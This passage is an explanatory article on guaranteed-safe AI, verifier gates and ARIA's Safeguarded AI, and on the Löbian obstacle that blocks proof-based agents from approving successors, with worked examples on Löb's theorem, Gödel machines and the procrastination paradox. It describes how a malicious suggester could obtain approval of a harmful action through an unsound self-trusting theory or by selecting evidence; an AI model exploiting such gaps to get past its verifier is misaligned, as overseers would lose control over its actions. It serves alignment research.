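# Does guaranteed-safe AI escape the problems of reflective stability and Vingean reflection?

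## What are reflective stability and guaranteed-safe AI?

An agent is reflectively stable if it keeps its goals or safety properties when it is able to change itself. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which nothing an AI proposes takes effect until a separate program, the verifier, has checked a mathematical argument that the proposal is safe. Both ideas come from concern about how people could rely on a system more capable than its builders.

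Older work, known as Friendly AI, aimed to have the AI itself prove things about its own future versions. This approach faced two problems. A consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and an agent cannot predict in detail what a smarter agent will do. Guaranteed-safe AI treats the AI as untrusted and has a separate verifier do the checking. That might remove both problems, or it might only move them to the people and programs that maintain the verifier.

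### What Friendly AI set out to prove

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the program its name. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. The AI would also have to stay benevolent as it changed, because an AI good at programming could rewrite its own code, and the new version could do the same. A successor is a system that an AI builds, or turns itself into, and that acts after it. For example, a chess program that writes a better search routine and lets the new version play the next game has produced a successor.

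In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) thought it likely that people would specify a generally intelligent system, which would then build or become a superintelligent one, rather than specify the superintelligent system directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the original system reasons about its own modifications.

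Even a small error rate compounds over many rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of keeping the AI's goals, the chance that they survive a thousand rewrites is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. This is the reason for wanting a proof that the goals will be kept. Engineers already used proofs to check chip designs before manufacture, and a program running on a chip is nearly deterministic, so a proof about the program ought to carry over to what the machine does. The proof would concern what the AI is trying to do. For example, inspecting the code of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could show that it looked for winning positions rather than losing ones, but nobody could prove from the code that it would win.

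Soares and Fallenstein accept the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that agents have a default incentive to preserve their goals, because an agent that wants something now will expect to get less of it if its future self wants something else. This incentive doesn't remove the need for proof, since an agent can intend to keep its goals and still make a mistake when it rewrites itself. Agents also have the same incentive to keep bad goals. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of an AI whose unchanging goal is the pressing of a "reward button", and which ends up filling the solar system with ever larger representations of its total reward. Friendly AI therefore needed both a good goal and a guarantee that the goal would not change.

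The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *reflective stability* defines an agent as stable in some respect if, given a choice of successors, it will build only those that think as it does in that respect. An agent that values only paperclips is stable in that value, because a successor with other values would make fewer paperclips. The entry's other example, a satisficer, lacks this stability. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected value passes some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10. Building another satisficer, with an expected value of 12, passes. Building a maximizer, which pursues the highest value it can get regardless of the harm to anything else, may have an expected value of 50, so it passes too. The satisficer can therefore approve its own kind, which the entry calls being "reflectively consistent", but it can also approve a very different agent, so it may lose its moderation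 the first time it rewrites itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) expressed the aim mathematically. It models self-modification through agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Work on the question continues in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025), which studies the conditions under which an agent's properties "tile" in this sense.

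### Theories, proofs, consistency and soundness

A theory is a formal system of axioms and rules in which a machine can check proofs. ZFC set theory, which is enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics, is one. A far smaller one deals with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, writes S(n) for the number after n, and has two axioms for addition:

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

A proof is a finite list of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a rule. To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, write 1 as S(0) and 2 as S(S(0)). Then

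S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)).

The axiom x + S(y) = S(x + y) gives the left-hand equality and x + 0 = x gives the right-hand one. Checking this only requires matching patterns, so a short, simple program can do it.

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. The little theory of addition is consistent, but adding the axiom 1 + 1 ≠ 2 would make it inconsistent, because it would then prove both 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 1 ≠ 2.

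A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. For example, suppose we add to the addition axioms the claim that some number x equals S(x). The resulting theory is consistent, because all its axioms hold in a number system with one extra element, infinity, that stays the same when 1 is added to it. But the new axiom is false for the ordinary numbers. Someone who relied on this theory would expect a program that searches through 0, 1, 2 and so on for such a number to stop eventually, but it would run forever. Similarly, a consistent theory could prove that an AI's successor is harmless when it isn't. A verifier is also called sound if it accepts only valid proofs. A verifier that skipped every tenth line of a proof would be unsound, even if the theory it used were sound.

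### The Vingean principle

Proof also appealed to these researchers for a reason related to intelligence rather than error rates. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI that acts as a general. Existing verification methods might show that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. The general has to run an entire war, and it is useful because it will come up with strategies nobody thought of beforehand.

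An agent that could predict a smarter agent's actions in detail would already be as smart. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to foresee what smarter-than-human agents will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains this with chess. If you knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it does by making those moves yourself. You can still be sure of the result without knowing the moves. As the program gets better, an onlooker can be more confident that it will win but is less able to say how.

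The principle applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play, so it does not cover noughts and crosses, where a child can learn the best reply to every move. A reader commented on the Arbital page that a patient person could carry out Deep Blue's computations on paper and so "predict" each move. That is right, but it would take far too long to be useful in a game. The principle rules out prediction only by a reasoner that can do less thinking than the agent it is predicting.

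An agent choosing a successor therefore can't work out what the successor would do in every situation and check whether it likes the results. If it could, it wouldn't need the successor. MIRI's *New report*, the January 2015 announcement of a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, adds that expected utility maximization, the usual mathematical model of a rational agent, fails to reflect the principle. The agent must instead reason about the successor abstractly, and doing this reliably is called Vingean reflection. People manage it informally. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* (2016) observes that Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing its moves, because they understood how it searched and had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

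Mathematics is well suited to statements of this kind. One can prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n without trying any of them, since n² + n = n(n + 1) and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. What a parent agent wants to prove about a successor B has the same form:

for every action a: if B does a, then a is acceptable.

The particular action appears only as one of the actions covered by a "for every" statement. MIRI considered proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, though it did not expect real agents to base their behavior entirely on them. Soares and Fallenstein also note that people already use formal logic when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software.

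Suppose B acts only when it has found a proof that its action is acceptable. The parent can then approve B without predicting B's actions, provided the parent knows that whatever B's theory proves is true. A statement of this kind, made inside a theory, is called a reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, a parent that relies on the same theory as B cannot prove this principle, so it cannot justify trusting B's proofs. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

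### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different concern, that testing cannot show an AI to be safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. The paper draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The paper, whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the same Steve Omohundro, calls for AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee that is also grounded in theory. Three components produce this guarantee.

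The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification in the world model, using a certificate, which is a proof or some other checkable object. One of the paper's examples is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory synthesizes them. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification excludes sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the AI has to verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

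An appendix gives the formal version. A guaranteed-safe system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, in which

- π is the AI's policy, which takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action;
- m is the world model, which takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next (a set, so as to leave room for uncertainty to which nobody can attach a number);
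- ψ is the specification, which gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1;
- V is the verifier, an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and whose answer must lie in some permissible range.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to the world model m. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, our confidence in a policy proved safe for n steps should be (1 − ε)^n. The risk compounds as it did over the thousand rewrites. They reply that every approach to safety rests on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

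"Verifier" covers a wide range in the paper, from nothing at all to a proof that a person can read:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates filled in at random, for wider coverage |
| 4 | Automated search for bad inputs, guided by the system's responses |
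| 5 | The same search, guided by the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | A method that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | Level 7, with a known bound on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero in the world model |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

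Only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Most of what AI companies do before a release, including red-teaming, falls in levels 1 to 4. Level 9 is sufficient for formal proofs, according to the paper, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no human could follow. People then have to understand the checker instead of the proof, but this doesn't explain why they should trust the checker.

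The verifier can examine a policy once before deployment, or examine each output as the AI produces it. The second arrangement is the gate, which consists of the verifier and the rule that no output takes effect without the verifier's approval. A gate needs a fallback policy, the default action to take when no output passes. Switching the system off is not always a suitable fallback, and the paper gives the example of a self-driving car at speed.

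Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly take no position on how the core AI is built, and it may be a neural network that nobody can interpret. The guarantee holds if the verifier uses the world model to establish that the AI's output meets the specification. In Friendly AI, by contrast, all hope of safety rested on the agent's inner workings.

The Löbian obstacle does not appear in the paper's main text or in its appendices, which cover the definition of harm and the formal definition above. The paper does show familiarity with related work, citing Yudkowsky's 2001 book and MIRI's research on agents that accept correction. A charitable explanation is that the problem has no obvious place in the definition, because V is a fixed algorithm that evaluates policies and is not required to evaluate itself. But the definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects of the AI that bear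 on the specification, and the effects of a capable AI may include other AIs, so the question of successors still arises.

### From gatekeeper to toolkit: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to build something of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed it and was its first director. Under the original thesis of early 2024, the programme would show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a gate, or "gatekeeper". Work began in mid-2024 on mathematical tools, specialized AI systems that could use them, and applications.

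By late 2025 general-purpose models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), he explains that the programme had dropped the specialized AI systems shortly before applications for the next round of funding closed. He had come to think that more likely than not no team would win the money, because most of the abilities the teams were meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. The £18m set aside for that work went to the tools.

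ARIA next turned the programme's applications towards cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects with £22m. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the original aim was to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than a general-purpose chat interface. That aim assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which proved false. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann succeeded him as director. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which runs to the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by letting large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware and control systems.

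None of the reasons for the change was a mathematical objection to the gate. ARIA dropped the political part of the plan but kept the proof checking. The new tools are meant to store only theorems that come with proofs, which Ammann says guarantee that the theorems are true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". Dalrymple also told ARIA that he wanted AI systems to be able to extend the toolkit themselves. If they help extend the verifier, it is no longer quite the fixed outside verifier of the 2024 definition.

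### Prediction, self-trust and stable goals

The difficulties of Friendly AI are better considered separately than as one big problem about self-reference, because an outside verifier may solve some of them but not others.

The Vingean principle stems from the difficulty of predicting what a smarter agent will do. If a gate checks each output before it takes effect, nobody has to predict what the AI will propose. But whether anyone can foresee the effects of a smarter AI's proposal still depends on the world model.

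The problem of self-trust arises when a theory has to prove its own soundness, or that of a theory at least as strong. It would exist even if no agent were smarter than any other. A verifier might run into this problem if it has to approve its own replacement, but may never do so if it only checks proofs about power grids or DNA.

An agent's goals are stable if it still values the same things after it has changed. An ordinary programming error can make it lose its goals, even when no paradox is involved. A gate does not rely on any assumption about what the AI wants, so the AI's goals could in principle drift arbitrarily far without harm. The specification, the world model and the verifier must then stay fixed instead, but the people in charge of them will eventually want to change all three.

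## Why can a proof-based agent not approve a successor like itself?

The Löbian obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Its eleven-line proof shows how little an agent has to assume about its own reliability before it can prove any statement, true or false.

### Löb's theorem

A theory of numbers can contain statements about its own proofs, because a proof is text and text can be coded as a number. If every symbol has a two-digit code, stringing the codes together turns a whole proof into one long number, and checking the proof becomes a calculation on that number. The small theory of addition described above is too weak to express such calculations. Peano arithmetic (PA), which adds multiplication and induction, is strong enough, and so is ZFC. Let T be any theory of this strength, and let □P be the arithmetical statement "some number codes a proof of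 P in T".

Every theorem of PA is true, so the statement □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") is true for every P. One might expect PA to prove all these statements. Löb showed that it proves them only in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the "trivial case", where PA already proves P itself. Writing ⊢ for "proves", the theorem is:

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

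For example, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a statement about colouring sets of numbers, is true, but PA does not prove it. PA therefore cannot prove the statement "if PA proves this theorem, then the theorem is true" either.

Löb's argument uses three facts about provability, which he set out in the same paper:

- (a) If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. When a proof exists, T can check it.
- (b) T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
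- (c) T ⊢ □A → □□A. T can prove that fact (a) holds.

The argument also needs a sentence that refers to itself, such as "If this sentence is true, then the Moon is made of cheese." If we suppose the sentence is true, then its condition is met, so the Moon is made of cheese. We have shown that if the sentence is true, the Moon is made of cheese. But this is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and the Moon is made of cheese.

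This paradox does not arise in arithmetic because no formula of arithmetic can express "true". A formula can express "provable", however. For any P, a standard construction called the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → P). In effect, L is the sentence "if I am provable, then P". The argument about the Moon works for L only if there is a way to get from "provable" back to "true", which the assumption □P → P provides.

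| Line | What T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Line 1 and fact (a) |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Line 2 and fact (b) |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Line 3 and fact (b) |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Fact (c) |
| 6 | □L → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | The assumption |
| 8 | □L → P | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □L | Line 9 and fact (a) |
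| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any P without the assumption, which enters at line 7. P follows four lines later. The proof doesn't depend on what P is about, so if T could prove "if T proves that this reactor is safe, then it is safe", T could also prove that the reactor is safe without using any facts about reactors.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", meaning that T is consistent. If T proves this statement, by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. So a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. A consistent T cannot prove its own soundness either, since soundness implies consistency.

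An agent can still accept a proof that it has in front of it. For any particular number n, T can prove "if n codes a proof of P, then P". If n does code a proof, T can repeat the proof and obtain P, and if n does not, T can verify that it doesn't. The difficulty is in proving the statement for all n at once, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the forum post *AI reflection problem*. An agent needs the general statement because, before it hands over to a successor, it has to know that every proof the successor might ever find will be reliable, including those it has not seen.

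### The suggester and the verifier

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described and named the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their agent has a goal G and performs an action b only after proving b → G in a theory T. By reading its child's code, a parent can prove that for every action b the child performs, T proves b → G, written □(b → G). To approve the child, the parent must prove b → G itself, but T cannot in general prove that □(b → G) implies b → G.

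Fallenstein and Soares (2014) analyze the problem for a more detailed agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They start from a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring to treat an agent as part of its environment. Some well-known models of AI assume that the agent's future self will choose well, but an agent in Orseau and Ring's framework has to work out what its future versions will do, as it would for any other machine. It can then consider a radical change to its own design the same way it considers moving a robot arm.

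The agent makes an observation o and chooses an action a. The number U(o, a), between 0 and 1, is the expected utility of that choice. The agent needs only a definition of U in the language of set theory, and never has to calculate it. The agent has three parts:

- a fallback policy f, which gives a default action f(o) for each observation;
- a suggester, which is intelligent but not fully trusted, and which offers an action a together with a proof in T that U(o, a) ≥ U(o, f(o));
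- a verifier, which checks the proof. If the proof is valid the agent does a, and otherwise it does f(o).

This is much like the gate of guaranteed-safe AI, with the suggester in the place of the untrusted AI.

Suppose the agent heats a greenhouse. Its fallback policy is to hold the temperature at 18°C, which is worth 0.5. The suggester may propose 20°C, but it has to prove that 20°C is worth at least 0.5.

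A person can see that this design is safe. The agent either does what the fallback policy would have done or does something that T proves to be at least as good. If the theorems of T are true, the agent never does worse than its fallback policy, even when the suggester is trying to do harm. "Do nothing" is an attractive fallback policy because it is unlikely to destroy the world. The argument assumes that T is sound, which most mathematicians would grant for ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to use the same argument about its successor.

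### Approving a successor

Suppose the suggester proposes an action a that installs a new version of the agent. The new version has its own suggester, a fallback policy f′ and a theory T′. It will make an observation o′, with probability P(o′), and respond with the action π′(o′). Its expected utilities at that point are U′. The verifier still requires a proof in T that U(o, a) ≥ U(o, f(o)), and Fallenstein and Soares construct one in the following steps. (Their version has an extra term for the possibility that something interferes with the agent's hardware, which makes no difference to the argument.)

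1. U(o, a) = Σ P(o′) · U′(o′, π′(o′)). The value of installing the new version is the average value of what it goes on to do.
2. Σ P(o′) · U′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ U(o, f(o)). The new version would do well enough even if it always used its fallback policy.
3. For every o′, either T′ proves that π′(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′), or π′(o′) is the same action as f′(o′). T can prove this from the new version's code, which has no other way of choosing an action.
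4. **For every o′ and every action a′, if T′ proves that a′ is at least as good as f′(o′), then a′ is at least as good as f′(o′).**
5. For every o′, U′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ U′(o′, f′(o′)). This follows from steps 3 and 4.
6. U(o, a) ≥ U(o, f(o)). This follows from steps 1, 2 and 5.

Suppose the greenhouse is equally likely to be cold or warm tomorrow, and the new fallback policy is worth 0.5 on a cold day and 0.6 on a warm one. Its average is 0.55, which is more than the old policy's 0.5, so step 2 holds. The new version does at least as well as its fallback policy on either day, so installing it is worth at least 0.55.

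Steps 1 and 2 concern the environment, and step 3 concerns a program. Step 4 requires T to prove that whatever T′ proves is true, at least for statements of this kind. This is a reflection principle, which Fallenstein and Soares assume in a general form: for every formula φ, T proves that for all n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

As Vingean reflection requires, the proof does not specify what temperature the new version will choose. If the new suggester were just a table with one temperature for cold days and another for warm ones, T could compare both temperatures with the fallback policy directly and would not need step 4. The Löbian obstacle therefore matters most for successors that are too complicated to simulate.

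### Adding the assertion, or leaving it out

An agent would naturally want its successor to use the same theory, so that T′ = T. One can construct a theory T that extends ZFC and contains the general form of step 4 as an axiom about itself. If φ is the statement 0 = 1, the axiom implies that T is consistent. T therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ(n) for all n, whatever φ is, so it proves that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback policy. In the greenhouse, T would prove that switching off the heating during a frost is at least as good as holding 18°C. Even a bug-free verifier would approve, because the proof is valid in T.

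Löb's proof shows how to construct this argument step by step, so a malicious suggester would not have to search for it, although it might be very long when written out in full. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need, given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long. In the theory T just described, k would be small because the general form of □P → P is an axiom.

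Now suppose T and T′ are both plain ZFC, without the extra axiom. Step 4 is no longer available, so the argument stops before step 5. The verifier receives no valid proof, and the agent follows its fallback policy. The same happens even if the new version differs from the old one only in having a faster sorting routine, or is identical to it.

People who believe that ZFC is sound can see that such an upgrade is harmless. They could give the agent a stronger theory, ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is sound. The agent could then approve successors that use ZFC, but not successors that use the stronger theory. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives a less wasteful workaround for a limited class of goals.

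### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares describe a case in which the obstacle protects the agent. The agent wants a certain button to get pressed and does not care when. At each time step, with no deadline, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

The agent might reason that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent waits. At the next step the same reasoning leads it to wait again, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

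The six steps above reproduce this reasoning exactly. There is only one possible observation, so it can be left out of the formulas. Let 1 be the action of pressing and 0 the action of waiting. Then

U(1) = 1

U(0) = U(whatever the agent does at the next step)

and the fallback policy is to press. The second equation is step 1. Step 2 holds because pressing at the next step is worth 1, the same as pressing now. Step 3 holds because at the next step the agent will either press or have a proof in T that its action is at least as good as pressing. By step 4, such a proof can be relied on. So whatever the agent does next is worth at least 1, and U(0) ≥ U(1). The verifier accepts this proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing.

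The first three steps are correct here, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so step 4 must be wrong. Each proof that waiting is fine relies only on a proof at the next step. Similarly, if the agent always waits, the definition of U(0) reduces to U(0) = U(0), which doesn't determine the value of waiting.

If the agent uses plain ZFC instead, it cannot prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, so it falls back on its default action and correctly presses the button. This is why Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". They add that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. This is hard to achieve because the argument for a harmless upgrade to the greenhouse has the same six steps as the argument for waiting forever. To accept the upgrade but refuse to wait forever, an agent has to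 consider something else, such as whether any agent in the chain of successors ever acts.

A deadline, such as a real task might have, removes the flaw in the informal reasoning, because the agent would have to press the button at the last step and its earlier decisions to wait could depend on that. But a theory that contains step 4 as an axiom about itself is inconsistent with or without a deadline.

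### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a machine that improves itself by proof is older than the work on tiling agents. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its environment, its rewards and its own initial code. (Including the code is not circular. Some programs can print themselves.) The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

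utility of switching to the new program now > utility of carrying on with the present code.

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that a rewrite chosen in this way is globally optimal in the sense that it also beats waiting for something better, because "carrying on" includes every alternative that the searcher might find later. He uses the same idea to answer the worry that a later rewrite could be destructive, since the proof that justifies the first rewrite must account for all the later rewrites that it makes possible.

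The theorem assumes that the machine's theory is consistent. Schmidhuber can assume this because he reasons about the machine from outside, but the machine cannot prove it. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a Gödel machine is essentially a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to remain one. If it considers turning itself into another Gödel machine with the same theory, it needs step 4 and runs into the Löbian obstacle.

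The target theorem adds another difficulty. To prove that a rewrite is better than continuing with its current program, the machine must prove a limit on how good continuing could be. But if its theory were inconsistent, the machine might later accept any program, and with luck that program could be the best one possible. The machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove its theory consistent. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine makes any change that provably does no harm. This helps little, since a new program would still have to match the best one possible.

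A proof-based program can sometimes approve a rewrite of itself. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment in which the machine gets the highest reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. The initial problem solver has a long set-up phase that earns no reward, and a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt it and start pressing. A reader commenting on *AI reflection problem* observed that in such simple cases the machine switches directly to the best strategy and never upgrades its proof verifier. For harder problems, the reader saw no reason why the search for a first rewrite should ever end, and thought Löb's theorem might be only one of many obstacles.

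Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. He doesn't consider this a serious drawback, because people cannot do much either when no proof exists. The greenhouse upgrade seems to be a counterexample, since someone who believes that ZFC is sound will approve it, while a machine that uses ZFC has to refuse. That person has no proof that ZFC is sound, only long experience of its use and an understanding of its axioms, and a Gödel machine cannot act on such grounds.

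In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs able to inspect and change themselves must supply a proof with every change, which would make it possible to prove properties of the whole system. For a property such as "never writes outside its own memory", the system doesn't have to prove anything about the soundness of its theory, as long as the proof checker stays the same.

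### Does the problem depend on formal proofs?

Fallenstein and Soares accept that a realistic agent would not act only on proofs, but they give two reasons for studying one that does. First, a self-improving AI would probably use some kind of formal logic whenever it wanted to be very sure of a property of its future code. Second, they expect similar problems in systems that don't use proofs, because the informal argument about the button doesn't use axioms or formulas. It requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough to rely on conclusions it has not seen. An agent makes the same mistake if it waits because it is confident that its later self will have a good reason to wait.

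The best evidence for this comes from work on probability. Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, partly in the hope of avoiding the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein later found that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* gives a related result, that such a system cannot assign any probability above zero to the joint claim that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy a certain reflection principle.

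The division between suggester and verifier also breaks down for agents that maximize expected utility, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The verifier can check a proof in isolation because new information cannot make a valid proof invalid. But a probability can change with each new piece of evidence, so a dishonest suggester could win approval by presenting only the evidence in favour of its proposal.

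Others think the obstacle is an illusion. The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent which acts on proofs in some logic already believes that the logic is sound, or it would have no reason to act on them. This belief lies outside the logic, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it, and the agent can extend it to proofs that other agents find. That is a fair description of how people trust mathematics, but it is less clear how to build it into an agent. If the agent can use the belief as a premise in its proofs, Löb's theorem applies again. If the belief is instead a separate rule, such as "approve any successor that uses the same theory", the agent could put off pressing the button forever, because the rule supplies all the trust that the informal argument needs.

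Another objection is that the model may be irrelevant to the AI that people eventually build. One reader of the tiling paper asked why anyone should model a self-improving AI as a theorem prover rather than as the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts its own weights. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start with some formal model, and that he would also be interested in a paper on how an economy could build another economy with the same basic prices. He compared the situation to early work on chess, arguing that a method of playing perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from Deep Blue, but that someone who can't describe even that method doesn't understand the problem well enough to write a practical program. The comparison supports studying the obstacle, but it doesn't show that an AI trained on data will face it.

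Recent papers on self-improvement still treat the Löbian obstacle as a real limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses it alongside new results from computability theory on systems that must verify a modification before adopting it. The paper concludes that better ways of measuring improvement cannot solve the problem on their own, and that one has to restrict the system, for example to bounded evaluations and a finite set of proposals. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the obstacle forbids full certification of a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. This condition is much easier to meet, but each approximate approval may carry some chance of error, and the risk accumulates over many rewrites.

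## How far did later work get around the obstacle?

An agent that relies on ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is sound can approve a successor that relies on plain ZFC. The simplest partial solution repeats this step. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the following axiom for every formula φ:

for all k, if Tₙ proves φ(k), then φ(k).

An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor with T₆, which can approve one with T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent has only T₀ left and cannot justify another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares note that every theory in this tower is consistent if one assumes ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from below by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer, smaller sets.

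A greenhouse controller that improved its code once a week would be stuck in less than two months. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would delay this by about nineteen years. Each successor also has a weaker theory than its parent, which is odd for a self-improving system.

Other work relaxed the assumptions about the environment instead. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) allows an attempted rewrite to fail, for instance because of a cosmic ray. The agent has to show that the rewrite is worthwhile even after counting the failures. In the greenhouse, the new fallback policy was worth 0.55 and the old one 0.5. If installation fails one time in ten and a failure is worth 0.2, the rewrite is worth at least 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.515, which is still above 0.5, so it passes. The proof still needs the same reflection principle for the successor's theory, so the Löbian obstacle remains.

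### An infinite sequence of sound theories

An agent cannot get around the limit by switching between two theories. Suppose theory A proves that B is consistent, and B proves that A is consistent. If A were inconsistent, B could verify the contradiction and so prove that A is inconsistent, which would make B inconsistent too. A can prove all of this, and it also proves that B is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, A is then inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, point out that the same argument rules out longer circles, but not an infinite sequence that never returns to its start.

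Fallenstein constructed such a sequence with Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Each theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic (PA) and one further axiom:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

T₅, for example, can check whether the number 5 codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, 5 does not code such a proof, so T₅ proves that T₆ is consistent.

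These theories are not obviously consistent, since each depends on the next without end. Fallenstein's argument works inside ZFC and starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest number, say 100, codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The extra axiom of T₁₀₀ has a false condition and adds nothing, so T₁₀₀ has the same theorems as PA. T₉₉ amounts to PA plus the consistency of PA, T₉₈ to PA plus the consistency of T₉₉, and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all theories built this way are consistent. It therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

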